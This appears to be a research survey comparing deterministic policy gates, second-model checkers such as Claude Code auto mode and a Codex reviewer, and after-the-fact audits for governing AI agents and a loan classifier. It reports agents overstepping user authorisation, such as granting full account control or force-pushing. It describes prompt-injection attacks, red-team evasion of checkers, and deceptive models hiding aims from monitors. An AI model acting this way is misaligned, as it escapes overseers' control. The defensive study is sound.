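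A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is weaker evidence because nobody repeated the run and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates fired on 43 of the model's 250 gated attempts, so it still proposed changes that the rules forbade. Newer models may do so less often, which would reduce the gain.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear in the tasks where they fired.

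| Model and tasks | Number of tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| gpt-5.2, a gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| gpt-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

For gpt-4o-mini, 25 of the 31 additional successes came from tasks where a gate fired. The other 6 could be due to chance.

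Reddy and colleagues also measured gate precision, the share of a gate's interventions that were warranted. They counted a block as warranted if the benchmark's reference solution avoided the same change, and as a false block if the reference solution made it. The audit included a fifth gate, on basic-economy fares, which the main experiment had left out. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

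| Gate | Blocks | False blocks | Gate precision | Success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read-first | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the benefit. The baggage gate was almost always wrong, even though the people who wrote it had the written policy to work from, and it would have kept making the same mistake because it was deterministic. The passenger gate never blocked wrongly, yet success rose when it was removed. That rise may be noise, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a compliant plan and failed all five times.

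The gates were most useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without the gates did so in at most 1 of 16. The cancellation gate reads the booking record, so the customer's false claims can't affect its decision.

Two negative controls show where gates don't help. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop is explained by a coding mistake that made the gates block corrected retries. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, the gate never fired in 200 cases and success barely changed (52.5% without it,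 51.0% with it). The benefit also depends on the choice of tasks, as the same gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12.4 on eight airline tasks picked for being rich in violations.

Part of the airline gain would not carry over to the lender. A blocked agent receives a reason and can try something else, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from that message rather than the block. A classifier doesn't try again. The gate would still stop the forbidden approval of the applicant at 43% from taking effect, but the lender would be left with an unresolved case.

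### The results for PCAS

Uchibeke cites PCAS as raising policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. That figure, the one most often associated with PCAS, comes from the paper's first version. The revised paper instead measures task success, with three leading models, on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench. The gate raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. These results don't contradict the earlier figure, because task success and compliance are different measures, but they are the better guide to what a gate adds to an agent's overall work.

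The small retail gain fits the negative control of Reddy and colleagues, but retail agents can still break the policy. Yu and colleagues, using a different model, found that 30.8% of the changes an ungated retail agent made broke a policy clause. A gate can therefore prevent many violations even where it barely affects task success.

Palumbo and colleagues report larger effects on security. In five trials, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent top-secret files to an attacker every time, but it never did so with the gate. In a medical system with several agents, the gate reduced unauthorised database accesses from 40 in 15 trials to none. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the gate reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 62.5% instead of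 83.7%.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Somebody has to translate the organisation's policy into predicates. People can make mistakes when they do this by hand, as the baggage gate shows, and it takes time because the airline and retail policies each run to hundreds of lines. Several groups therefore compile the policy document automatically. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues generate guard code for each tool before deployment, and the guards run before each action.

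Most of these compilers translate the policy with a language model, which can omit a clause, invent one or misread a condition. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check coverage (every relevant requirement has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule has a basis in the text). *VIGIL* (2026) prompts the model to answer "Unsupported" when it can't ground a rule in the material it has. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compiles policies into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and admits an action only with a proof that the formal policy allows it. But the proof starts from the formal policy, so it wouldn't detect a mistake in the translation.

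Yu and colleagues measured how often the translations are defective. Their compiler uses a language model to extract candidate rules, runs this step five times and keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produce. The model must choose conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person prepares. Ordinary software then checks each candidate against the list of tools. This check repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have started. Others required the customer's confirmation even to look up a flight. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

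A rule can also pass these checks and still misstate the policy. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time one is appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations and finding that it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The lender could test a new rule the same way on last quarter's applications before switching it on.

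After these checks, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. With these rules in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke a policy clause fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. In the airline test, the agent also made fewer changes overall, 116 compared with 353 without the gate. Task success still held steady or improved.

In one AgentDojo test, set in an office messaging system, the tradeoff between security and usefulness was much worse. One rule had never fired because it relied on information the tool didn't supply, so the compiler broadened it. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

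### Rules written for a single task

Compiled rules suit an agent with one job. A general assistant is harder to govern, because whether it may send money depends on what the user has just asked for. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft a new policy for each request, and a fixed engine then enforces that policy. The drafting model receives only the request and the descriptions of the tools, so malicious text in an email or web page can't influence it.

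For the request "Refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy might require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow it to send money only to a sender in that list and only in the amount received. The engine tracks which steps the agent has completed and what each one returned, and denies any call that doesn't fit a permitted sequence. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list stored online, the policy at first allows the agent only to fetch the list, and the drafting model writes the remaining rules once the contents are known.

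Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On a sample of 20 longer tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon, four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still permitted any way to reach the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, Sapien ruled out 62–85%, depending on the model, compared with 22–35% for the list.

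Drafting the policies is slow. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, while each deterministic check took less than a millisecond. The drafting model also guesses wrongly about data it hasn't seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

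This design weakens the argument from determinism. The engine always gives the same verdict under a given policy, but the drafting model might write a different policy for the same request tomorrow. An auditor can still reproduce a verdict if the log contains the full policy, but nobody can read the rules in advance, and identical requests may be treated differently. That would be a serious defect for a lender, and an unnecessary one, since four written rules cover the one kind of decision its classifier makes.

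A model can also help write permanent rules. Yu and colleagues cite results from AgentSpec, a language for rules that software checks while an agent runs. In those results, rules that a language model wrote for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. The rules were usually right when they fired, but they missed about three in ten of the cases they should have caught. A draft like that would give the lender few false blocks but many missed violations, so its reviewers should look mainly for missing rules.

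### Policies that no predicate captures

The main objection to fixed rules is that much of an organisation's policy can't be written as a true-or-false test on data it has. Reddy and colleagues accept that their own gates have this limit, and say that policies requiring legal interpretation or human judgement need something richer. Kaptein and colleagues reply that most organisational policies are simple threshold rules, such as checks on whether a required step has happened or a limit has been passed, but they don't give a count.

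Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, did count. They went through the policies of three agent benchmarks sentence by sentence and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 95% needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or asking the user to confirm. The remaining requirements fell into four groups:

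- rules about tone and manner, such as staying neutral;
- bans on made-up information;
- instructions to follow steps in a certain order, such as asking for the traveller's details before the trip's;
- rules that call for common sense, such as offering no compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.

The 74% applies to policies already written with some precision, which are uncommon. Of 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 stated no safety or security policy, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". A language model wrote one of the three policies they analysed. They had asked it for verifiable rules, but judged only 34 of its 57 requirements enforceable. They call their estimate conservative because others might find ways to enforce more, though the share could easily be lower for a typical company handbook.

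They reply that an organisation can often reword a requirement until code can check it. An airline could block compensation until the customer's message consists of the word "compensation". That is cruder than the original rule, but code can enforce it every time. The airline could also split a booking into two stages, so that the agent can't reach the trip details before it has the traveller's details. The lender could reword its purpose rule in the same way, by requiring that the loan be paid directly to the roofer against an invoice. The homeowner with gambling debts then couldn't spend the money on them, but the lender would also turn away an honest borrower who plans to do the roof herself. Rewording makes the rule enforceable by changing what it forbids, so the lender has to decide whether the new rule is close enough to what it wanted.

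Other requirements are hard to reword as fixed rules. In Sapien's tests, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as what a file or message said, which no deterministic predicate could judge. Tiffany and colleagues therefore add narrow questions for a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. The model's answers can only restrict what the fixed rules permit. An attacker who fools the model can change the email's content, but the agent can still send only one email, only to the recipient the user named, and only after reading the document.

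Fixed rules outside the model limit the damage when the model wrongly approves a request, but they don't help when it wrongly rejects one. In one test, a user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, but the bank's records listed it as a one-off payment, and the model rejected the legitimate change.

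## The case for a second model as the checker

No field in a loan application records whether the stated purpose is misleading, so the purpose rule calls for judgement. Many rules for software agents also call for judgement, because the same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an internal example in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to grant a role with full control of the account. A fixed rule against granting that role would have stopped the agent, but also anyone who needed to appoint an administrator. A gate can separate the two cases only if it can determine what the person consented to.

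People can make that judgement if a prompt asks them to approve each action, but advocates of a second model argue that people who face hundreds of these prompts stop reading them. They say a model checks the last action as thoroughly as the first.

### Why approval prompts wear out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, most of these actions need the user's approval, and users approve 97% of the prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are safe. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual actions, though they may reject a plan because they want something else built. Users' settings are stronger evidence, because 62% of all users have at some point turned off the prompts or at least those for shell commands (typed instructions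 to the operating system), and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Other researchers describe the same habit. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, reports that participants clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65% came to approve more often and 35% less often. The effort they put into comments is more consistent with habit than with growing trust.

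Some of the trouble comes from the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). A better prompt might help with the second problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes one that links each action to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined consequences, but the user would still have hundreds of prompts to read.

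### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a second model. It appeared as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A proposed action passes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. If the user or the user's company has written a rule that denies an action or always requires a prompt for it, ordinary software applies that rule.
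2. An allowlist lets through tools that only read or search, along with narrow permissions that the user has granted, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, such as running any Python program, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the checker.
3. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, since the developer can review them through version control.
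4. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The checker works in two stages, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The fast stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the reasoning stage receives the same input with a different final instruction. This stage compares the action with the block rules, looks for exceptions, checks what the user authorised and gives the final verdict. Slow, compute-intensive reasoning is therefore used only for the few actions that the fast stage flags.

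The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system removes the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could lead the checker to a wrong decision. It also removes the results of the agent's commands, because a web page or file might contain hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the checker did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

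Withholding the results can leave the checker without evidence it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the checker blocks a forced deletion when the folder's name came only from earlier output. The agent can try again with the full name written out, or the user can name the folder.

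The lender could copy part of this design by withholding the classifier's score of 0.81 from the second model, which doesn't need it and might be swayed by a high score. But the second model has to read the applicant's account of why she wants the loan, because the purpose rule is about that account, and she has the most to gain from misleading the model. Auto mode can discard much of the text that an attacker might have written.

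Claude Code returns a denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode asks the user, or ends the run if no user is available. If the checker fails to give a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. A false block does little harm because the agent usually needs only one more attempt. The lender's classifier doesn't retry, so a doubtful case would have to go to a loan officer.

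### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the checker on three sets of actions. One set contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed violations | 6.6% | 17% |
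| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed violations | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can release an action but can't block one that the fast stage allowed. Adding it can therefore only reduce false blocks and increase missed violations. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the reasoning stage prevented about 810 false blocks. However, it also caused the checker to miss about nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

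In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged the consent. For example, it might see that a command was a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for it. This weakens the argument for a second model, since judging consent was supposed to be one of the reasons to use one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement over running with no prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

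*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar checker for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate agent reviews any action that would leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

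The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and Anthropic's checker caught 83% of real ones. The test cases differ too much to rank the two systems, but both companies report missing roughly one in ten or more of these actions.

### People and the checker on the same commands

Anthropic compared its checker with human reviewers by hiring 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

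Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester rejected 6 that auto mode allowed, so both stopped 137 and both allowed 110. Requiring the tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, which means that reviewers this careless add almost nothing as a second check.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the argument about fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why testers who had just begun let through about 83% of the commands. Some may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command, in which case clearer prompts could help.

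The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so developers at work might read more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers would have stopped harmless ones. Even so, the gap is so large that accounting for these limitations is unlikely to reverse it for commands this clearly dangerous.

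Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm scoring 7 or higher in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

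Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. People who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier, which would raise the manual figure even if both gates worked equally well.

The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, 6 of which involve serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 6. If it flags 100 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among them is 6%. If it flags 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands also look suspicious, the rate is 2.4%. The harm is the same in both modes, but manual approval looks more than twice as bad. To rule this out, Anthropic would need the rate among all sessions, and preferably random assignment of users to modes.

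### Hard denials that override the model

A company can use a second model and still keep fixed rules, most simply by giving the rules a veto. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step processes, does this for content moderation. A language model labels a message safe, review or block. Ordinary code then searches the message for phone numbers, email addresses and banned words, and changes the label to "block" if it finds one. In the recipe's example, the model labels a friendly product review safe, but the code blocks it because it contains an email address. The log records the model's reasoning beside the override, so an auditor can see where the model and the code disagreed.

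Claude Code applies its fixed rules before the model. The order doesn't change the final decision, because a block from either one is enough. Running the rules first saves a call to the model, but running them last gives the auditor the model's verdict on every case. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, who use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, and leave the rest to the checker.

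Auto mode also has rules called "hard denials" inside the checker, and these are weaker than the name implies. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out their order of precedence:

- A hard denial blocks the action whatever the user has said.
- A soft denial blocks the action unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

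Both kinds of denial rule are written in ordinary prose, which the model has to interpret. A user's consent can't override a hard denial, but the denial still depends on the model recognising that the rule applies. Anthropic tells companies to write a fixed rule for any action that must never run. It gives the same advice for instructions such as "don't push until I review", because the checker reads them from the conversation and loses them if the software drops that message when shortening the conversation.

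*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi et al., 2025) describes a data-access controller that applies fixed gates after most of the model's work. When an employee requests a dataset, a language model examines in stages what the request is for, who is asking, how sensitive the data are, whether there is a business need and which regulations apply. Ten fixed gates then deny the request outright if, for example, it states no purpose or would share data outside the company without an agreement. If no gate denies it, the controller weighs the risks and approves the request, denies it or approves it with conditions, such as replacing names with codes.

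The model alone decided 10 of 14 synthetic cases correctly, and the gates raised that to 13. In all three corrected cases, the model had approved with conditions a request that the controller should have denied. Fourteen cases are enough to illustrate the design but too few to estimate its reliability, and the 95% interval for the final score runs from 69% to 99%.

These gates also depend partly on the model, because the code applies them to facts that the model has extracted. If the model treats "for general analysis" as a sufficient purpose, the gate against requests without a purpose doesn't fire.

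### Probability thresholds and executable checks

*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a decision gate for agents. JevAct divides the work more cleanly, using code for whatever can be determined from the records and a model only for questions that depend on the conversation. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy for each tool that changes data into a function that computes facts from the records, a list of yes-or-no questions, and a logical rule that combines the answers. When an airline agent proposes to cancel a booking, the function calculates how many hours have passed since the customer made it. The model answers questions such as whether the customer asked to cancel or was only enquiring.

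Kev-27B, the model that answers the yes-or-no questions, returns a probability for each answer instead of text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. If the lender asked whether an applicant's documents fit her stated purpose and the model returned a 0.20 probability of "yes", the approval would still go through. JevAct flags an action if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule. The agent then gets feedback and can revise its proposal twice.

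In a single run of 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, each part contributed differently:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Every change flagged once, without a check | 50.0% |

Most of the gain came from the code, which supports the case for fixed rules outside the model. The last row suggests that a second attempt alone wasn't enough for GPT-4.1. But telling another agent, gpt-oss-120b, to reconsider every change raised the share of tasks it solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. In telecoms tasks, JevAct also checks whether an agent is giving up too soon. All eight agents improved on these tasks, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

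In a test of the questions on 260 proposed changes with known answers, Kev-27B flagged 32 of the 101 wrong changes and only 2 of the 159 correct ones at the 0.05 threshold. Of the wrong changes, 42 violated nothing the questions covered, because the questions came from the airline's policy and the mistake was about what the customer wanted. A better judge would have needed different questions to catch those.

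Once an agent has used up its revisions, JevAct also lets its next proposal take effect without a check. This prevents the gate from blocking an agent forever, but it means an agent that persists with a bad action can carry it out. A lender couldn't accept that, and would need the last step to be a referral.

### Written playbooks for the judge

A model given only the official policy has to settle borderline cases by itself. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, keep the policy text and the model fixed and add a short playbook of rules for such cases. Their method, LEDGER, learns 10 or 11 rules from a few hundred labelled examples. Each rule includes conditions for when it applies and when it doesn't. The model considers exceptions before violations and must cite the rule behind each verdict. For the lender's purpose rule, an exception might cover a homeowner who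 plans to do her own building work, unless the file shows that she rents.

LEDGER also uses the citations to count how many mistakes each rule corrected and how many correct verdicts it made wrong. It then freezes the reliable rules, rewrites the doubtful ones and deletes those that do harm or go unused. Without this step, a rule written to fix one error often causes errors in other cases that contain the same words.

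Badhe and Tiwari tested the playbooks on two collections of social media posts and one of consumer contracts. They measured accuracy with Macro-F1, which balances wrong and missed labels within each class and then averages across the classes. A false positive is an item that the model wrongly put in the most serious violation class, such as a merely offensive post that it labelled hate speech. They count false positives only among posts that mention particular social groups and contract items on certain topics, such as liability.

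| Test | Macro-F1, policy alone | Macro-F1, with playbook | False positives, policy alone | False positives, with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (posts) | 58.9% | 68.4% | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| SBIC (posts) | 69.5% | 73.7% | 7.4% | 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS (contracts) | 74.9% | 86.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |

The playbook made the model more accurate on all three datasets, but on SBIC it also made the model harsher on posts about the groups that the method was meant to protect. Wrong labels on those posts rose only from 2 to 5 out of 27, but the rise has a plausible cause. The policy alone mostly missed violations on SBIC, so LEDGER added more rules for finding them.

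An auditor can dispute a verdict more easily if it cites a rule number than if it is an unexplained "block". The model cited a rule in 88% to 99.6% of its verdicts on these tests. But the citation is the model's report of its reasons, and nothing proves that the rule produced the verdict. A fixed rule engine's log is better evidence because the rule that fires causes the verdict.

### Whether the checker shares the agent's weaknesses

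The most serious objection to a second model is that it may fail on the same cases as the first. If an agent proposes a harmful action because it misread the request, a checker with similar training may misread it in the same way. The checker's miss rate on the agent's actual mistakes, which is the figure that matters, could therefore be much higher than its miss rate on errors in general. *Think Before You Act* cites Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that a decision model of the same type as Kev-27B tended to make errors that overlapped with those of ordinary language-model judges.

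Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are a direct test of whether similar models share blind spots, because Claude proposed the actions and another Claude model checked them. The checker caught 83%, so the two models don't share all their blind spots. But the set contains only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged later. It leaves out any mistake that looked reasonable to everyone, which is the kind a similar model is most likely to miss.

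The JevAct experiments also tested different judges behind the same gate. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 67.3% when GPT-4.1 also acted as judge, and between 68.0% and 72.0% with three other language models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, it was 65.3% with Haiku as judge and between 64.7% and 66.0% with the others. Self-checking therefore reduced the success rate little, if at all. These results aren't conclusive, because the code checks caught many of the errors whichever model was the judge.

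Designers can also make the checker differ from the agent without using a different model. Trębacz and colleagues stress the difference in roles: the agent's training rewards finishing the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the checker only has to decide whether an action should run. Auto mode also gives the checker different information by hiding the agent's reasoning from it. Neither difference helps when the request is unclear, because the agent and the checker read the same request.

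Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts they wrote so that the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not, and judged 253 resulting actions one by one. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The checker evaluated 160 of the actions, missing 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers chose hard prompts and ran the test in April, before Anthropic's later improvements, so the figures don't contradict the 17% or describe everyday use. The results show that the checker's reliability depends heavily on users saying exactly what they want.

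Outside testers have also got harmful actions past checkers of this kind. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

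In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The checker accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks. A checker's effect is clearer in OpenAI's results from the same test, where the reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The software developer Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of the result for Claude.

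Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees, and they treat models that deliberately hide their aims as out of scope. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for this danger, including monitoring of the agent's written reasoning, which auto mode's checker doesn't receive.

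## The case for auditing decisions afterwards

A gate has to approve or block an action before it happens, so its designers have to foresee which cases should pass. Etalle and Winsborough (2007), in *A posteriori compliance control*, accept that prevention can offer theoretical guarantees, but argue that it is inflexible when something unforeseen happens. They add that most preventive systems either handle only certain kinds of policy or lose control of data once it moves to another system. They propose letting people act and deterring violations with the threat of a penalty. Under their proposal, software uses logs to verify that past actions were authorised, and data goes only to users who can be punished and whose systems an auditor can inspect. They regard this as a complement to prevention.

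Under this approach, the invented lender would pay out every loan the classifier approves, keep a full record, and later hold someone responsible for any approval that broke the rules.

### Justifying an action after the fact

Cederquist, Corin, Dekker and colleagues (2007), in *Audit-based compliance control*, turned the idea into a formal procedure. A user acts first and, if an auditor asks, has to prove that the policy allowed the action. The proof is a logical derivation from policies that the user received and actions in the log, so a program can check it. Dekker, in *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*, his doctoral thesis of 2009, gives an example with two colleagues:

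1. Alice tells Bob that he may read a document, and Bob's log records the message.
2. Bob reads the document without checking whether Alice had the right to give him permission.
3. An auditor finds this access in the audit trail and asks Bob to justify it.
4. Bob sends a proof based on Alice's message, and the auditor's program checks it.
5. The auditor, who now knows about Alice's part, asks her to justify giving the permission.

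If Alice gave Bob permission she had no right to give, she takes the blame instead of him. Bob also does the harder part of the computation, because he has to search for a proof and the auditor only has to check it. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

Hospitals were a main motivating example for auditing decisions afterwards. Whether a nurse may open a patient's record can depend on the hospital's rules, the patient's consent, whether the doctor who asked is a certified physician, whether both are treating the patient, and whether it is an emergency. If a gate blocks the nurse because it lacks one of these facts, the patient may be misdiagnosed or have a test repeated unnecessarily. Dekker cites a 2003 estimate that incomplete or inaccurate medical information affected 170,000 patients a year, though access rules can account for only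 some of these cases. His system lets the doctor keep working and deal with missing consent or an outdated policy later. The designers of AORTA, the Dutch national infrastructure for health records, similarly let all doctors open records but require them to be able to account for their use.

Gates can also drive people to work around them. Schneier (2009), in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, quotes research on file sharing, according to which people who can't share files through the official system will find other ways, usually with less confidentiality and a poorer audit trail. A strict gate may therefore lead to more violations and fewer records of them. The branch manager who releases loan funds from an old console would be an example.

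Dekker assumes that the audit trail captures the important actions and cannot be forged or bypassed, and that users cannot disappear before they have answered for what they did. He considers this realistic for a hospital or a company but not for an online video store with thousands of customers on different continents. He also keeps ordinary access control at the edge of the system to shut outsiders out.

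The hospital argument applies only partly to a classifier. A doctor who overrides a rule may have noticed something the rule's author didn't foresee, such as an unconscious patient who can't consent. The lender's classifier has only the form and the credit file. It may still weigh those facts better than a crude rule does, as Fannie Mae's updated model did for one of its two borrowers above the old debt limit. But penalties can't deter a classifier, so they have to deter the people who build, approve and run it.

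### How to audit a classifier

An audit needs a richer log than a gate does, because the auditor wants to know what happened after the decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each prediction with its context, giving every dataset a unique identifier, and recording enough about each training run to reconstruct how the model came about. The lender's log would need:

- the inputs, the scores and the output;
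- the versions of the model, the approval threshold and the policy;
- any verdict from a gate or a loan officer, with the reason;
- the action that followed and, later, whether the borrower repaid;
- the applicant's group, stored where the classifier can't read it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and models work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, if an entry reads only "approved by officer", an auditor can't tell whether the officer opened the file.

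The next step is to choose cases. Software can recheck the identity rule and the debt limit on every approval in the log, but the purpose rule needs a sample because a person has to read each file. Suppose the lender made 20,000 loans in a year and its reviewers have time to read 400 files. In 1,000 of the loans, something looks odd, such as a tenant borrowing for a new roof. The reviewers read 200 of these and find 30 misleading purposes, then read 200 of the other 19,000 and find 2. Scaling up gives estimates of 150 loans in the first group and 190 in the second, or 1.7% of all loans. Dividing 32 by 400 would give 8%, which is too high because the reviewers read a larger share of the suspicious files.

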